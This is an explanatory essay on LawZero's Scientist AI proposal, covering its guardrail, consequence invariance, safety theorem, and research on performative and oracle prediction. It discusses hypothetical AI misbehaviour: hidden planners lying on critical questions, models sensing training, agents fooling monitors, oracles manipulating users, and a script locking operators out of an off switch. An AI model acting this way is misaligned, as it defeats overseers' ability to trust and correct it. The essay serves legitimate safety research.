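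Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. Each copy of the claim in its training data would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat it. A model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make the claim, without necessarily treating the claim as true.

A small calculation shows how a claim can count as evidence without counting as a fact. Suppose three independent sources say that a drug works. Before hearing from them, the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2. Each source would say the drug works with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The odds that the drug works are then

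(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.5)³ ≈ 1.46

which is a probability of 1.46/2.46, or about 0.59. A model that imitates the sources answers a different question, which is how likely the next source is to say that the drug works. That probability is 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.74. The gap between 0.59 and 0.74 is the difference between estimating the truth and predicting what people say.

If all three sources copied the same press release, they count as one source, and the probability is only about 0.31. Adding names and dates to claims does not, by itself, show which sources are independent. The Predictor has to learn this from the data, and an attacker who created thousands of apparently unrelated websites could make that much harder. Bengio and colleagues think contextualization gives some protection against false data, but they don't claim that it would stop attacks that affect much of the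 data or corrupt the contextualizing software.

They also specify what that software must achieve but not how to write it. Its most serious mistake would be to write a false claim in factual syntax, because the Predictor would then treat the claim as certain. The design reduces this risk by treating a statement as a communication act whenever there is doubt.

### Facts that the data do not contain

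Outside mathematics and science, nearly all training text consists of claims, so the Predictor would rarely see the factual syntax that people need for their questions. The design therefore adds unobserved facts to training as latent variables, the statistical term for unobserved quantities. Whenever a record reports a claim, the system must consider the truth of that claim as one possible explanation for why somebody made it.

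Suppose a clinic reports that a drug works. The report could have several explanations. For example, the drug may work, the clinic may have run a poor trial, or the manufacturer may have paid for a good result. The model gives each explanation a probability, and training favours the probabilities that best account for all the records together. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations because one fact can explain many records. If the drug works, this helps explain laboratory measurements, doctors' prescriptions and patients' reports in several languages, whereas a payment to one clinic explains only that clinic's report.

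### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and estimates

P(y | x, D)

where D is the fixed set of contextualized records. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating an initial weighting of hypotheses, called the prior, on all the records. The prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when every answer matches.

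Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what the answers will cause. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance about a drug that nobody has studied properly. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions. The safety argument covers only a Predictor that starts as a randomly initialized network and learns from contextualized data. An existing language model may already have acquired goals by imitation.

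Some questions are too hard to answer in one step. For these, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might be relevant, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what it implies. Suppose the Explainer suggests that the quality of the drug's trial matters. With invented numbers, the Predictor might give a 60% chance that the trial was sound, an 80% chance that the drug works if it was, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The answer is then

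0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

In practice, the system would average over a small sample of such explanations. It can also show them to the user, who can then see the steps behind the final number.

The Explainer doesn't have to be as trustworthy as the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the pair to computer science systems in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" produces arguments and a limited but reliable "verifier" checks them. If the Explainer produces a false or self-serving statement, the Predictor can give it a low probability. This protects better against false statements than against missing ones. If the Explainer leaves out the possibility that the three sources shared a sponsor, the Predictor may count them as independent, and every step in the explanation could still look reasonable.

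### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold passes questions to the Predictor and runs any tools a task requires. Bengio and colleagues want any goals in the system to appear in the scaffold's code, where people can read and audit them.

Before it releases an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. People describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two probabilities on a scale called log-odds:

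logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

A negative result counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α.

Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the scaffold withholds an answer and 1% if it releases it. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, an increase of about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. This threshold allows the odds of harm to grow by a factor of up to about 2.7, so the scaffold could release an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%.

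Because the rule compares odds, it allows only small increases in risk when the initial risk is low, but much larger ones when it is high. If the chance of harm is already 10%, a threshold of 1 allows an answer to raise it to almost 23%. That is an increase of nearly 13 percentage points, whereas the rule blocked an increase of 0.9 points in the first example. Designers would probably want a lower threshold for situations that are already dangerous.

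Small increases in risk can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass, but if their effects were additive, together they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 89%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. They leave open how a designer would prove that the limits on single answers keep the total within budget.

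The rule is also cautious only when withholding an answer is safer than giving it. That is true of a recipe for a nerve agent, but withholding a shortage forecast from a hospital that relies on it could harm patients. The scaffold would need some other safe default for such cases.

The guardrail can also check the actions of an AI agent. If the hospital's buyer tried to order 400 vials, the Predictor could estimate the chance that the order would leave other hospitals without the drug, and the scaffold could block the order if that chance were too high. Companies already use AI to monitor their agents, but Bengio sees problems with both common approaches. A more capable agent may easily fool a small monitor, and a monitor made from a large language model may have unwanted goals. A Scientist AI could in principle be both capable and honest.

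An honest guardrail still makes mistakes, and an agent may learn to find them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest is hopeless for any guardrail, because no neural network is perfect. He suggests, among other remedies, that the Predictor estimate its own reliability and reject cases where its answer may be wrong. This should stop some attacks, though an agent might also find cases where that estimate is wrong.

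### Consequence invariance

Contextualization is supposed to keep the Predictor from absorbing other people's goals. Consequence invariance is supposed to keep training from giving it goals of its own. It requires that training never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers have on the world, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired. The requirement rules out several common methods:

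- reinforcement learning from human ratings
- reinforcement learning in which the model acts on an environment and gets rewards for the results
- planning methods that reward a model for the effects it is predicted to have, even if those effects never happen
- training on a Predictor's errors after its release, which it could reduce by making events easier to predict
- choosing between saved versions of a Predictor by how well things went after people used them

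*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives another reason not to reward future accuracy. A Predictor that learned to reduce its future errors might bias its answers so that engineers would give it more computing power.

The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, which it must do to be useful as a guardrail. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that an order of 400 vials will cause a shortage elsewhere. Training can correct that number if the posterior is 25%, but it must not reward the Predictor for having prevented the shortage. This distinction is harder to apply when a forecast helps make itself true, so the scaffold needs explicit rules for choosing between forecasts when more than one would be self-consistent.

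Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, requiring training to treat two possible futures in the same way if the prior does not distinguish between them. In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's forecast influences each step, so that any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A Predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +5 could forecast "right" whenever the counter was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. But swapping left and right leaves this world unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor would have to pull the counter towards −5 as strongly as towards +5. It could still pull the counter towards zero, because the swap does not move zero.

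The definition excludes a preference only where there is a suitable symmetry, and real events are rarely as symmetrical as the counter in the example. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies the definition. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to test from a system's answers alone, and that they have not fully worked out how the formal definition relates to the plain one.

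Events after a Predictor's release may enter a later Predictor's training data as ordinary records. Each training run then remains independent of its own effects, but people would still choose which Predictors to keep using. If LawZero's customers preferred Predictors whose answers had convenient results, they would make the same mistake as the hospital group that kept whichever forecaster had run for the most days.

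### The safety theorem

A network that starts with random weights has no coherent goals, and the ideal posterior has no stake in the effects of its answers. A Predictor might still become dangerous somewhere between the two. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance of this:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit the designers choose.

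The definition of R_shell sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are, on average, from the posterior. Within each band, some fraction of the Predictors that random initialisation could produce are dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would be 100%, which is no useful limit on the risk.

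The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The dangerous fraction after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so also on average across them. Showing that these two numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for it instead of measurements.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. Suppose this requires the guardrail to miss a harmful message 100 times for each of 100 users, or 10,000 times in total. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

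0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues use this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. A real network's errors probably wouldn't be independent, because it uses the same weights for every question. A single false belief, such as "flattery never harms anyone", could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 within some band had that belief, R_shell would be at least 0.001 no matter how many users the chatbot had.

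They partly recognise this problem in an appendix, where they note that dangerous Predictors could be far more common if a network can easily develop the relevant errors without changing its overall score. The design is meant to prevent this by giving questions about harm a substantial share of the training, so that a false belief about flattery would worsen the score. This helps if the data contain good evidence about flattery, but how much it helps is unknown.

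C_bad should be small because a consequence-invariant training process receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous ones by accident, for example if they shared a useful feature with accurate ones. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect, and consequence invariance is the main reason to believe that the limit is low.

Researchers cannot currently calculate either number. They could search for dangerous Predictors among trained networks with similar scores, and finding many would show that the argument had failed. Finding none would be weaker evidence for the argument, because the search might have missed them. Measuring R_shell directly also looks very hard, because the bands that matter most contain accurate networks, and random weights almost never produce one.

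Bengio and colleagues provide a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so deploying it becomes as safe as deploying a system that uses the posterior. That is safe only if the posterior is a good enough guardrail. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is poisonous, even a guardrail using the exact posterior would allow the chemical's release.

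In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the probability of a Predictor pursuing a difficult, harmful goal is astronomically small. That would follow if R_shell were anywhere near the figure in the chatbot example and C_bad were modest. On present evidence, this is a reasonable hope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is more cautious, calling the argument a formal case with assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

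### Could a goal arise anyway?

One objection is that a network might develop a goal even though training never rewards one. To predict what people will do, the Predictor has to model how they plan, deceive and compete. Some part of the network might begin to plan toward a goal of its own, giving accurate answers most of the time and false ones in the few cases that mattered to that goal.

The theorem is meant to cover this case, because it counts dangerous Predictors regardless of how they became dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would have to distort many safety-relevant answers in a coordinated way, that such patterns are rare, and that training penalises the distortions. The Explainer might also expose the goal, since a false answer would need reasons that fit the Predictor's other probabilities.

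This reply is convincing for a planner that lies often, but a planner that lied only once, on an exceptionally important question, would reduce accuracy very little. The argument doesn't cover the harm a single mistaken answer could cause, so a cautious operator would not let any single answer decide something irreversible.

A related objection is that the posterior might favour a sinister explanation, for example that a hidden strategist produced much of the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor can assign high probability to such a strategist without becoming one, just as a detective can believe there is a murderer without becoming one. The Predictor would then also assign a higher probability to the harm the strategist might cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

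### Would factual questions get factual answers?

Users would ask the Predictor questions in factual syntax, such as whether a drug works. In many fields, its training data would contain almost no confirmed answers in that form, so it might learn that "the drug works" means something close to "experts say that the drug works". The two usually agree, so the mistake would be hard to notice, and it would matter most where the experts were wrong.

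Bengio and colleagues argue that a factual statement gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain. "The drug works", for example, has to fit measurements, contradictions, translations and the statements of people who disagree. A distorted meaning might fit some of this evidence but should explain the evidence as a whole less well. They propose testing the Predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim, and checking that paraphrases and translations get the same answer.

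These tests could detect many failures, but they are less useful against a Predictor that has learned to report a well-informed expert's opinion, because its answers would be consistent in every language. A more revealing test would use questions that experts confidently got wrong and later measurements settled, with those measurements excluded from the training data. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that drift in the meaning of latent variables might prove to be a hard part of the programme, and that he couldn't completely rule it out.

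The problem is part of a broader one, called eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio argues that the Scientist AI doesn't completely solve this but can still be safe. He imagines using the Predictor to label statements "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, he argues, it might label a statement "unknown" even if it had computed the answer, but it would not confidently give a false answer.

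That argument applies directly only to statements whose truth follows from the data. Future harm is uncertain, so Bengio uses statements about its probability instead. "The posterior probability of a shortage is between 20% and 25%" is already mathematically true or false, even though no one yet knows whether the order will cause a shortage. The Predictor can then learn to give reliable ranges, and a guardrail can block any action for which the upper end of the range is too high.

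For a guardrail, withholding an answer is much less dangerous than lying, because the scaffold can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse, though withholding makes the system less useful. The argument also depends on the factual syntax keeping its intended meaning. A Predictor could use "shortage" correctly in the sense it learned in training and still mislead a pharmacist who means something else by it.

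### Approximation and missing experiments

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over everything people can express in language. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy results describe what happens as computing power grows, and that operators can leave a safety margin for errors in the meantime. If the Predictor's estimates are usually within 2 percentage points of the posterior and the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the guardrail should block anything with an estimated risk above 3%.

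They are most concerned about confident mistakes. One measure they propose counts a failure when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% but the posterior is below 90%. They show that such failures become rare as training continues if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, so it adds little independent support. It is also an average over ordinary questions, so it doesn't show that failures would be rare on the unusual questions an agent would ask to get past a guardrail.

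Passive data may also fail to reveal causes. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have helped them, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. An experiment can settle this, but the Predictor doesn't run experiments. Its training data would include the results of many past experiments, and it could help people design new ones. It may still learn more slowly than an AI that can test its own ideas, particularly in fields with little research.

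### Doubts outside LawZero

Two commenters on a forum post about the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), think the plan would need government help even if the technology worked. Linch is sceptical of the overall strategy, partly because a system that only answers questions may have much less impact than one that acts. Michael Dickens expects a Scientist AI would still lead to everyone's death, though he considers it a better starting point than current methods.

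Linch suggests that people could ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a planned alignment method would lead to disaster. Dickens predicts that many would never ask. If the AI gave an 88.5% chance of disaster, he expects that a few people would stop and others would go ahead because they feared more reckless competitors. He therefore thinks the approach is more promising if a global ban, or something else, first prevents anyone from building superintelligent AI.

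This is a strong objection to relying on the Scientist AI alone, but it doesn't bear on whether the Predictor would be honest. Bengio also thinks technical safety is insufficient. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, and he calls for international agreements on both risks.

### What the safety argument leaves out

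The theorem addresses only the danger that the Predictor itself acquires hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse of honest answers, ordinary mistakes that happen to cause harm, attacks through specially written questions, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents that developers build around a Predictor. It also assumes that nobody has deliberately chosen the prior or the data to produce a harmful result.

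LawZero's announcement concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument roughly supports this for hidden goals, since a Predictor closer to the posterior has less room for strategic lies. But greater accuracy can reduce safety when people misuse the system, because a more accurate answer about how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous.

Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict access to the system. They think a public version might need only two main rules: users could ask only in factual syntax, and they couldn't ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a particular drug. Another copy of the Scientist AI would screen out questions about what an agent would do, along with any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. The rules wouldn't be enough without this screening, because many dangerous questions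 are purely factual.

### What LawZero has built and tested

Most of the published work on the Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 safety paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor, and it leaves open the engineering problems of building the contextualizing software and approximating the posterior efficiently.

LawZero has published one related experiment, which tested whether ordinary language models can detect interference with their internal activity. The researchers blanked out some of a model's internal values, or added random noise to them, while it processed a particular sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. They tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. All of them easily found the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out values during training, so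 a model might use this ability to tell when it is in training and behave differently. The result supports Bengio's worry about current models, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI design.

LawZero has two lines of experiments on the Scientist AI itself. In one, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it adapts existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI. Adapting a model is faster and could show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability, but the safety theorem wouldn't apply to the result. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first rough versions would probably not meet the theorem's conditions either, though he thinks they could be useful as guardrails.

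He expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because the Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and most of the same raw data. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the spring of 2026, but a model on the scale of those built by the leading companies would cost billions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

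## Whether answering questions is a way of acting

The hospital's forecaster can only show a pharmacist a number, but the pharmacist may buy more stock because of it. Some researchers therefore object that answering a question is a way of acting. Genewein and colleagues describe a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. They argue that even if the model's only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an implicit incentive to control the future so that its predictions come true. They say it also has an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions whose answers are easier to predict.

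The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Answers affect the world, because people read them and act on them.
- A system that lowers its future prediction error gains by making the world more predictable.
- An oracle therefore has a reason to choose its answers for their effects, which makes it an agent that acts through text.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such a prediction may make itself wrong or true. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers along other roads, while a forecast that a share price will rise can attract buyers. Such effects are clearly common, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, since a forecast that nobody reads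 changes nothing. Sometimes the effect is the purpose of the forecast, as when a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it.

An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows how a prediction can fulfil itself. Over five rounds, 201 people made the same kind of choice, and after each round they learned the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI's method of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour shifted towards its predictions.

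### How accuracy can reward a shortage

Suppose hundreds of hospitals read the same forecast of a drug shortage. If the announced chance is below 50%, they buy normally and the true chance is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, they stockpile and the true chance is 95%. Announcements of 10% and 95% would therefore both be accurate.

Developers often score forecasts by squared error, (q − outcome)², where q is the forecast and the outcome is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. If the forecast equals the true chance p, the expected error is

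p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the higher one. The forecast that causes the shortage has about half the error, because a nearly certain shortage is easier to predict than an occasional one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded low error would therefore push the forecaster towards predicting 95% once it had tried both, even if nobody wanted a shortage.

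Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, distinguish optimal forecasts from stable ones. An optimal forecast has the best expected score when its own effects are taken into account, while a stable forecast has the best expected score given the conditions it has produced. Another way to train on errors is to keep refitting a forecaster to recent outcomes, which tends to lead to a stable forecast. Refitting removes the preference for a shortage, but the forecasts can still cause one. If the forecaster starts by giving a shortage a 10% chance, shortages occur 10% of the time and the forecast stays there. If it starts at 60%, the forecast causes stockpiling, shortages occur 95% of the time, and the forecast moves up to 95%.

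The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI announces a chance p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions make the true chance

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, and an announcement of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the true chance becomes 94.6% and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. An AI that minimised this error would exaggerate the danger and make the run more likely.

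Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. When reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both accurate and best-scoring. For yes-or-no questions, developers can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast close to an accurate one if the forecast's influence is limited, but no rule does this in general for questions with more than two possible answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that standard rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that avoids this.

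Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, worry about much more capable systems. They point out that life is fairly chaotic, so the world might be easiest to predict if a hostile superintelligence had killed everyone or taken control of them. An oracle would need enormous influence to bring that about, whereas a forecast can cause a drug shortage just because readers respond to it.

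### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for an oracle that they assume to be extremely intelligent and eager to escape its confinement. Their counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. On a small, random share of occasions, called erasures, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone sees its answer. The reward is

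R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the eventual value F.

In the drug example, hospitals buy normally when the answer is erased, so the true chance of a shortage is 10%. The expected squared error is then 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and about 0.81 for a forecast of 95%. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it does best by forecasting 10%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

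This oracle learns slowly because only erased answers are scored. With erasures on 2% of occasions, 1,000 questions produce only 20 scored answers, and the hospitals do not receive those 20 forecasts. The automatic process must also be able to check each outcome. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is erased.

Another drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those people read. The forum post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good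 questions to put to such oracles, concedes that an answer about another world might not mean anything real to its users.

Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer is often an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that will prove false because someone prevents the danger. It describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to hide the real ones. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

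Repeated questions can undo the design. After an erasure, the hospital's staff will be tempted to ask again in different words. Rubi and Johannes note that the oracle would then learn from a world its answers had influenced. They also imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

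### Limiting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that its users consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. An answer from such a list can't contain a message that persuades someone to release the oracle. The oracle must also seek a reward for only one answer at a time, or it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless.

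The main drawback of limiting message length is that answers carry less information, and using more oracles does not easily solve this. Suppose the longest safe message is 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. If users ask two oracles for half the answer each, the two might combine their halves into a dangerous message, unless the users can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

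People always read this oracle's answers, so a short list does not remove the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the hospitals ask only whether the drug will run short, and stockpile if the answer is "yes". If the oracle answers "yes", it will be right 95% of the time, and if it answers "no", 90%, so an oracle rewarded for being right will answer "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They consider questions like the shortage one the worst, because an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one.

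### Asking about a different world

Developers could instead ask for the chance of a shortage in a world where the answer has no effect. For the drug, this gives a single answer, 10%, which a system with a good model of causes could produce without any erasures. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this answer describes the wrong world, because the assumption that it has no effect is false as soon as someone reads the answer.

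How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose another drug has a 60% chance of running short without a warning, but a warning would cut the chance to 20% by making hospitals switch to a substitute. A pharmacist deciding whether to switch needs the 60% figure, while a patient deciding whether to look for another treatment needs the 20% figure. It can also be hard to define a world without the oracle. Rubi and Johannes point out that people there would have reason to build another oracle and ask it the same question. If the question rules out all oracles, the answer may describe a world too different from the real one to be useful.

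Forecasts can also be conditional on how people respond, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes. For the first drug, the forecaster would report a 10% chance of a shortage if hospitals buy normally and a 95% chance if they stockpile. Neither number depends on the announcement, as long as the announcement affects the shortage only through the hospitals' purchases. The two numbers are also more useful than one because they show the hospitals that stockpiling causes the problem.

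Events test only the forecast for the choice the hospitals make, so a forecaster could gain by lying about the other. If it reported a 99% chance of a shortage with normal buying, the hospitals might stockpile, and its accurate 95% forecast for stockpiling would then earn a better score than an accurate 10% forecast for normal buying would have. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to produce accurate conditional forecasts, though they find rules that work under further assumptions.

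### Forecasts that stay true once announced

Bengio and colleagues keep the question about the real world and ask for a forecast that remains correct after its release. Their consistency condition is

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y in context x. The "do" means something outside the Predictor sets the answer to q, so the Predictor accounts for the answer's effects without using it as evidence about earlier events. In effect, the scaffold tests hypothetical announcements of a 10% chance of a shortage, then 20% and so on, and looks for one that equals the Predictor's resulting estimate.

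The drug example has two solutions, 10% and 95%. An announcement of 30% fails because the true chance would then be 10%. Other cases have no solution. Suppose a forecast below 50% leaves manufacturers unprepared, with an 80% chance of a shortage, while a forecast of 50% or more gets them to increase production and cuts the chance to 20%. Every announcement would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release a forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch. Here that is 50%, which is 30 percentage points too high. Such cases arise only when people's reactions change abruptly. As Heitzig recounts, Herbert Simon and other economists proved in 1954 that a solution exists whenever the true chance varies continuously with the announcement.

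When there are several solutions, the scaffold selects one using criteria that its designers write down in advance and that others can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which would select 10%. The people who write and approve the scaffold's rules are therefore deciding what should happen in the world, though this is much better than leaving the decision to a neural network whose reasons nobody can inspect. The decision is easy for a drug shortage, which nobody wants. A rule about harm would be much more controversial if a trusted forecast could determine which of two candidates won an election.

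Heitzig tries to remove the system's choice by having it report a set of probabilities. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it or ignored it completely. If hospitals buy normally without a forecast, the smallest set for the drug contains only 10%. Under an alternative rule, the set also includes every self-fulfilling forecast. If hospitals respond to any answer by either buying normally or stockpiling, this larger set contains 10% and 95%.

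Designers still have to choose between the two rules, and the choice can matter a great deal. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about a startup's chance of success, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would prove accurate if given. Without a forecast, the chance would be 40%. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out both good outcomes, 80% and 90%. The alternative set runs from 10% to 90%, which treats the outcomes equally but gives the founder little guidance.

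### Does the objection apply to the Scientist AI?

The Scientist AI's answers would affect the world, and it would be useless if they didn't. But the premise about prediction error in Genewein and colleagues' argument fails here, because under consequence invariance the Predictor would gain nothing in training by causing a shortage. Their argument works for an oracle that learns from its future errors, but it doesn't show that this Predictor has any goal to pursue through its answers.

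The Predictor and scaffold together are harder to classify. A scaffold that searches for a self-consistent forecast looks like an agent by Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would announce a different forecast if hospitals reacted differently. If it also prefers the less harmful forecast, it has a modest goal about the world, though people can read that goal in its code.

A Predictor might also learn to use its influence even though training never rewards this. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own answers affected the outcome, so a model that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could fit the data equally well. They don't know how to make the safer result more likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Predictor on questions about what would follow from different answers, and creating small artificial situations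 in which its forecasts affect the outcome. This should help, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. For instance, if a forecast has never been announced, the hospitals have no record of what happens after it is.

Buyers could also restore the incentive by accident, even if they judge forecasters only by accuracy. Suppose the hospital group's northern and southern hospitals buy from separate suppliers. The group tries one company's forecaster in the north and another's in the south, then renews the contract of whichever has the lower squared error. If the northern forecaster announces 10% and the southern one 95%, the group will probably keep the southern one, whose forecast caused shortages. It could avoid this by asking both companies to keep their forecasts sealed from all buyers until the end of the month.

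## Whether non-agentic systems stay non-agentic and stay competitive

Customers can make a forecaster agentic by accident, if they keep whichever version gets the results they like, or on purpose, with a few lines of code. Critics of non-agentic AI add that agents will be more capable than predictors, and that companies will buy agents even if they are more dangerous. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

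### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose a trader who wants to corner the market in an antibiotic gets access to a powerful predictor. The trader writes a script that describes the market and prompts the predictor to predict what an expert with this aim would do next. The script takes that action, adds the result to the description and repeats the process. The loop imitates someone pursuing the trader's aim, even though the predictor has no goals.

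A script can also plan without imitating anyone. It asks how likely a goal G is after each available action a, and picks

a* = argmax P(G | do(a))

Both scripts use abilities that the predictor needs for its ordinary work. Shortages depend partly on what traders do, so a system that couldn't predict a trader's next move would forecast shortages badly. A guardrail has to estimate what an action will cause, and the planning script uses the same kind of estimate. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an accurate model of how the world responds to actions is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, without further data. Developers could prevent conversion by keeping knowledge of how to act out of the predictor, but they would lose most of the predictions people want from it.

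The two scripts carry different risks. An imitation of a human trader will probably stop where a human trader would. The planning script chooses whichever action has the highest estimated chance of achieving its goal. If that goal is full shelves, it might estimate a 90% chance of success if it carries on normally and 94% if it first locks the pharmacists out of the off switch. It will then lock them out, even though the predictor itself has no goal of avoiding shutdown. One advantage over an agent with learned goals is that anyone can read the goal in the script.

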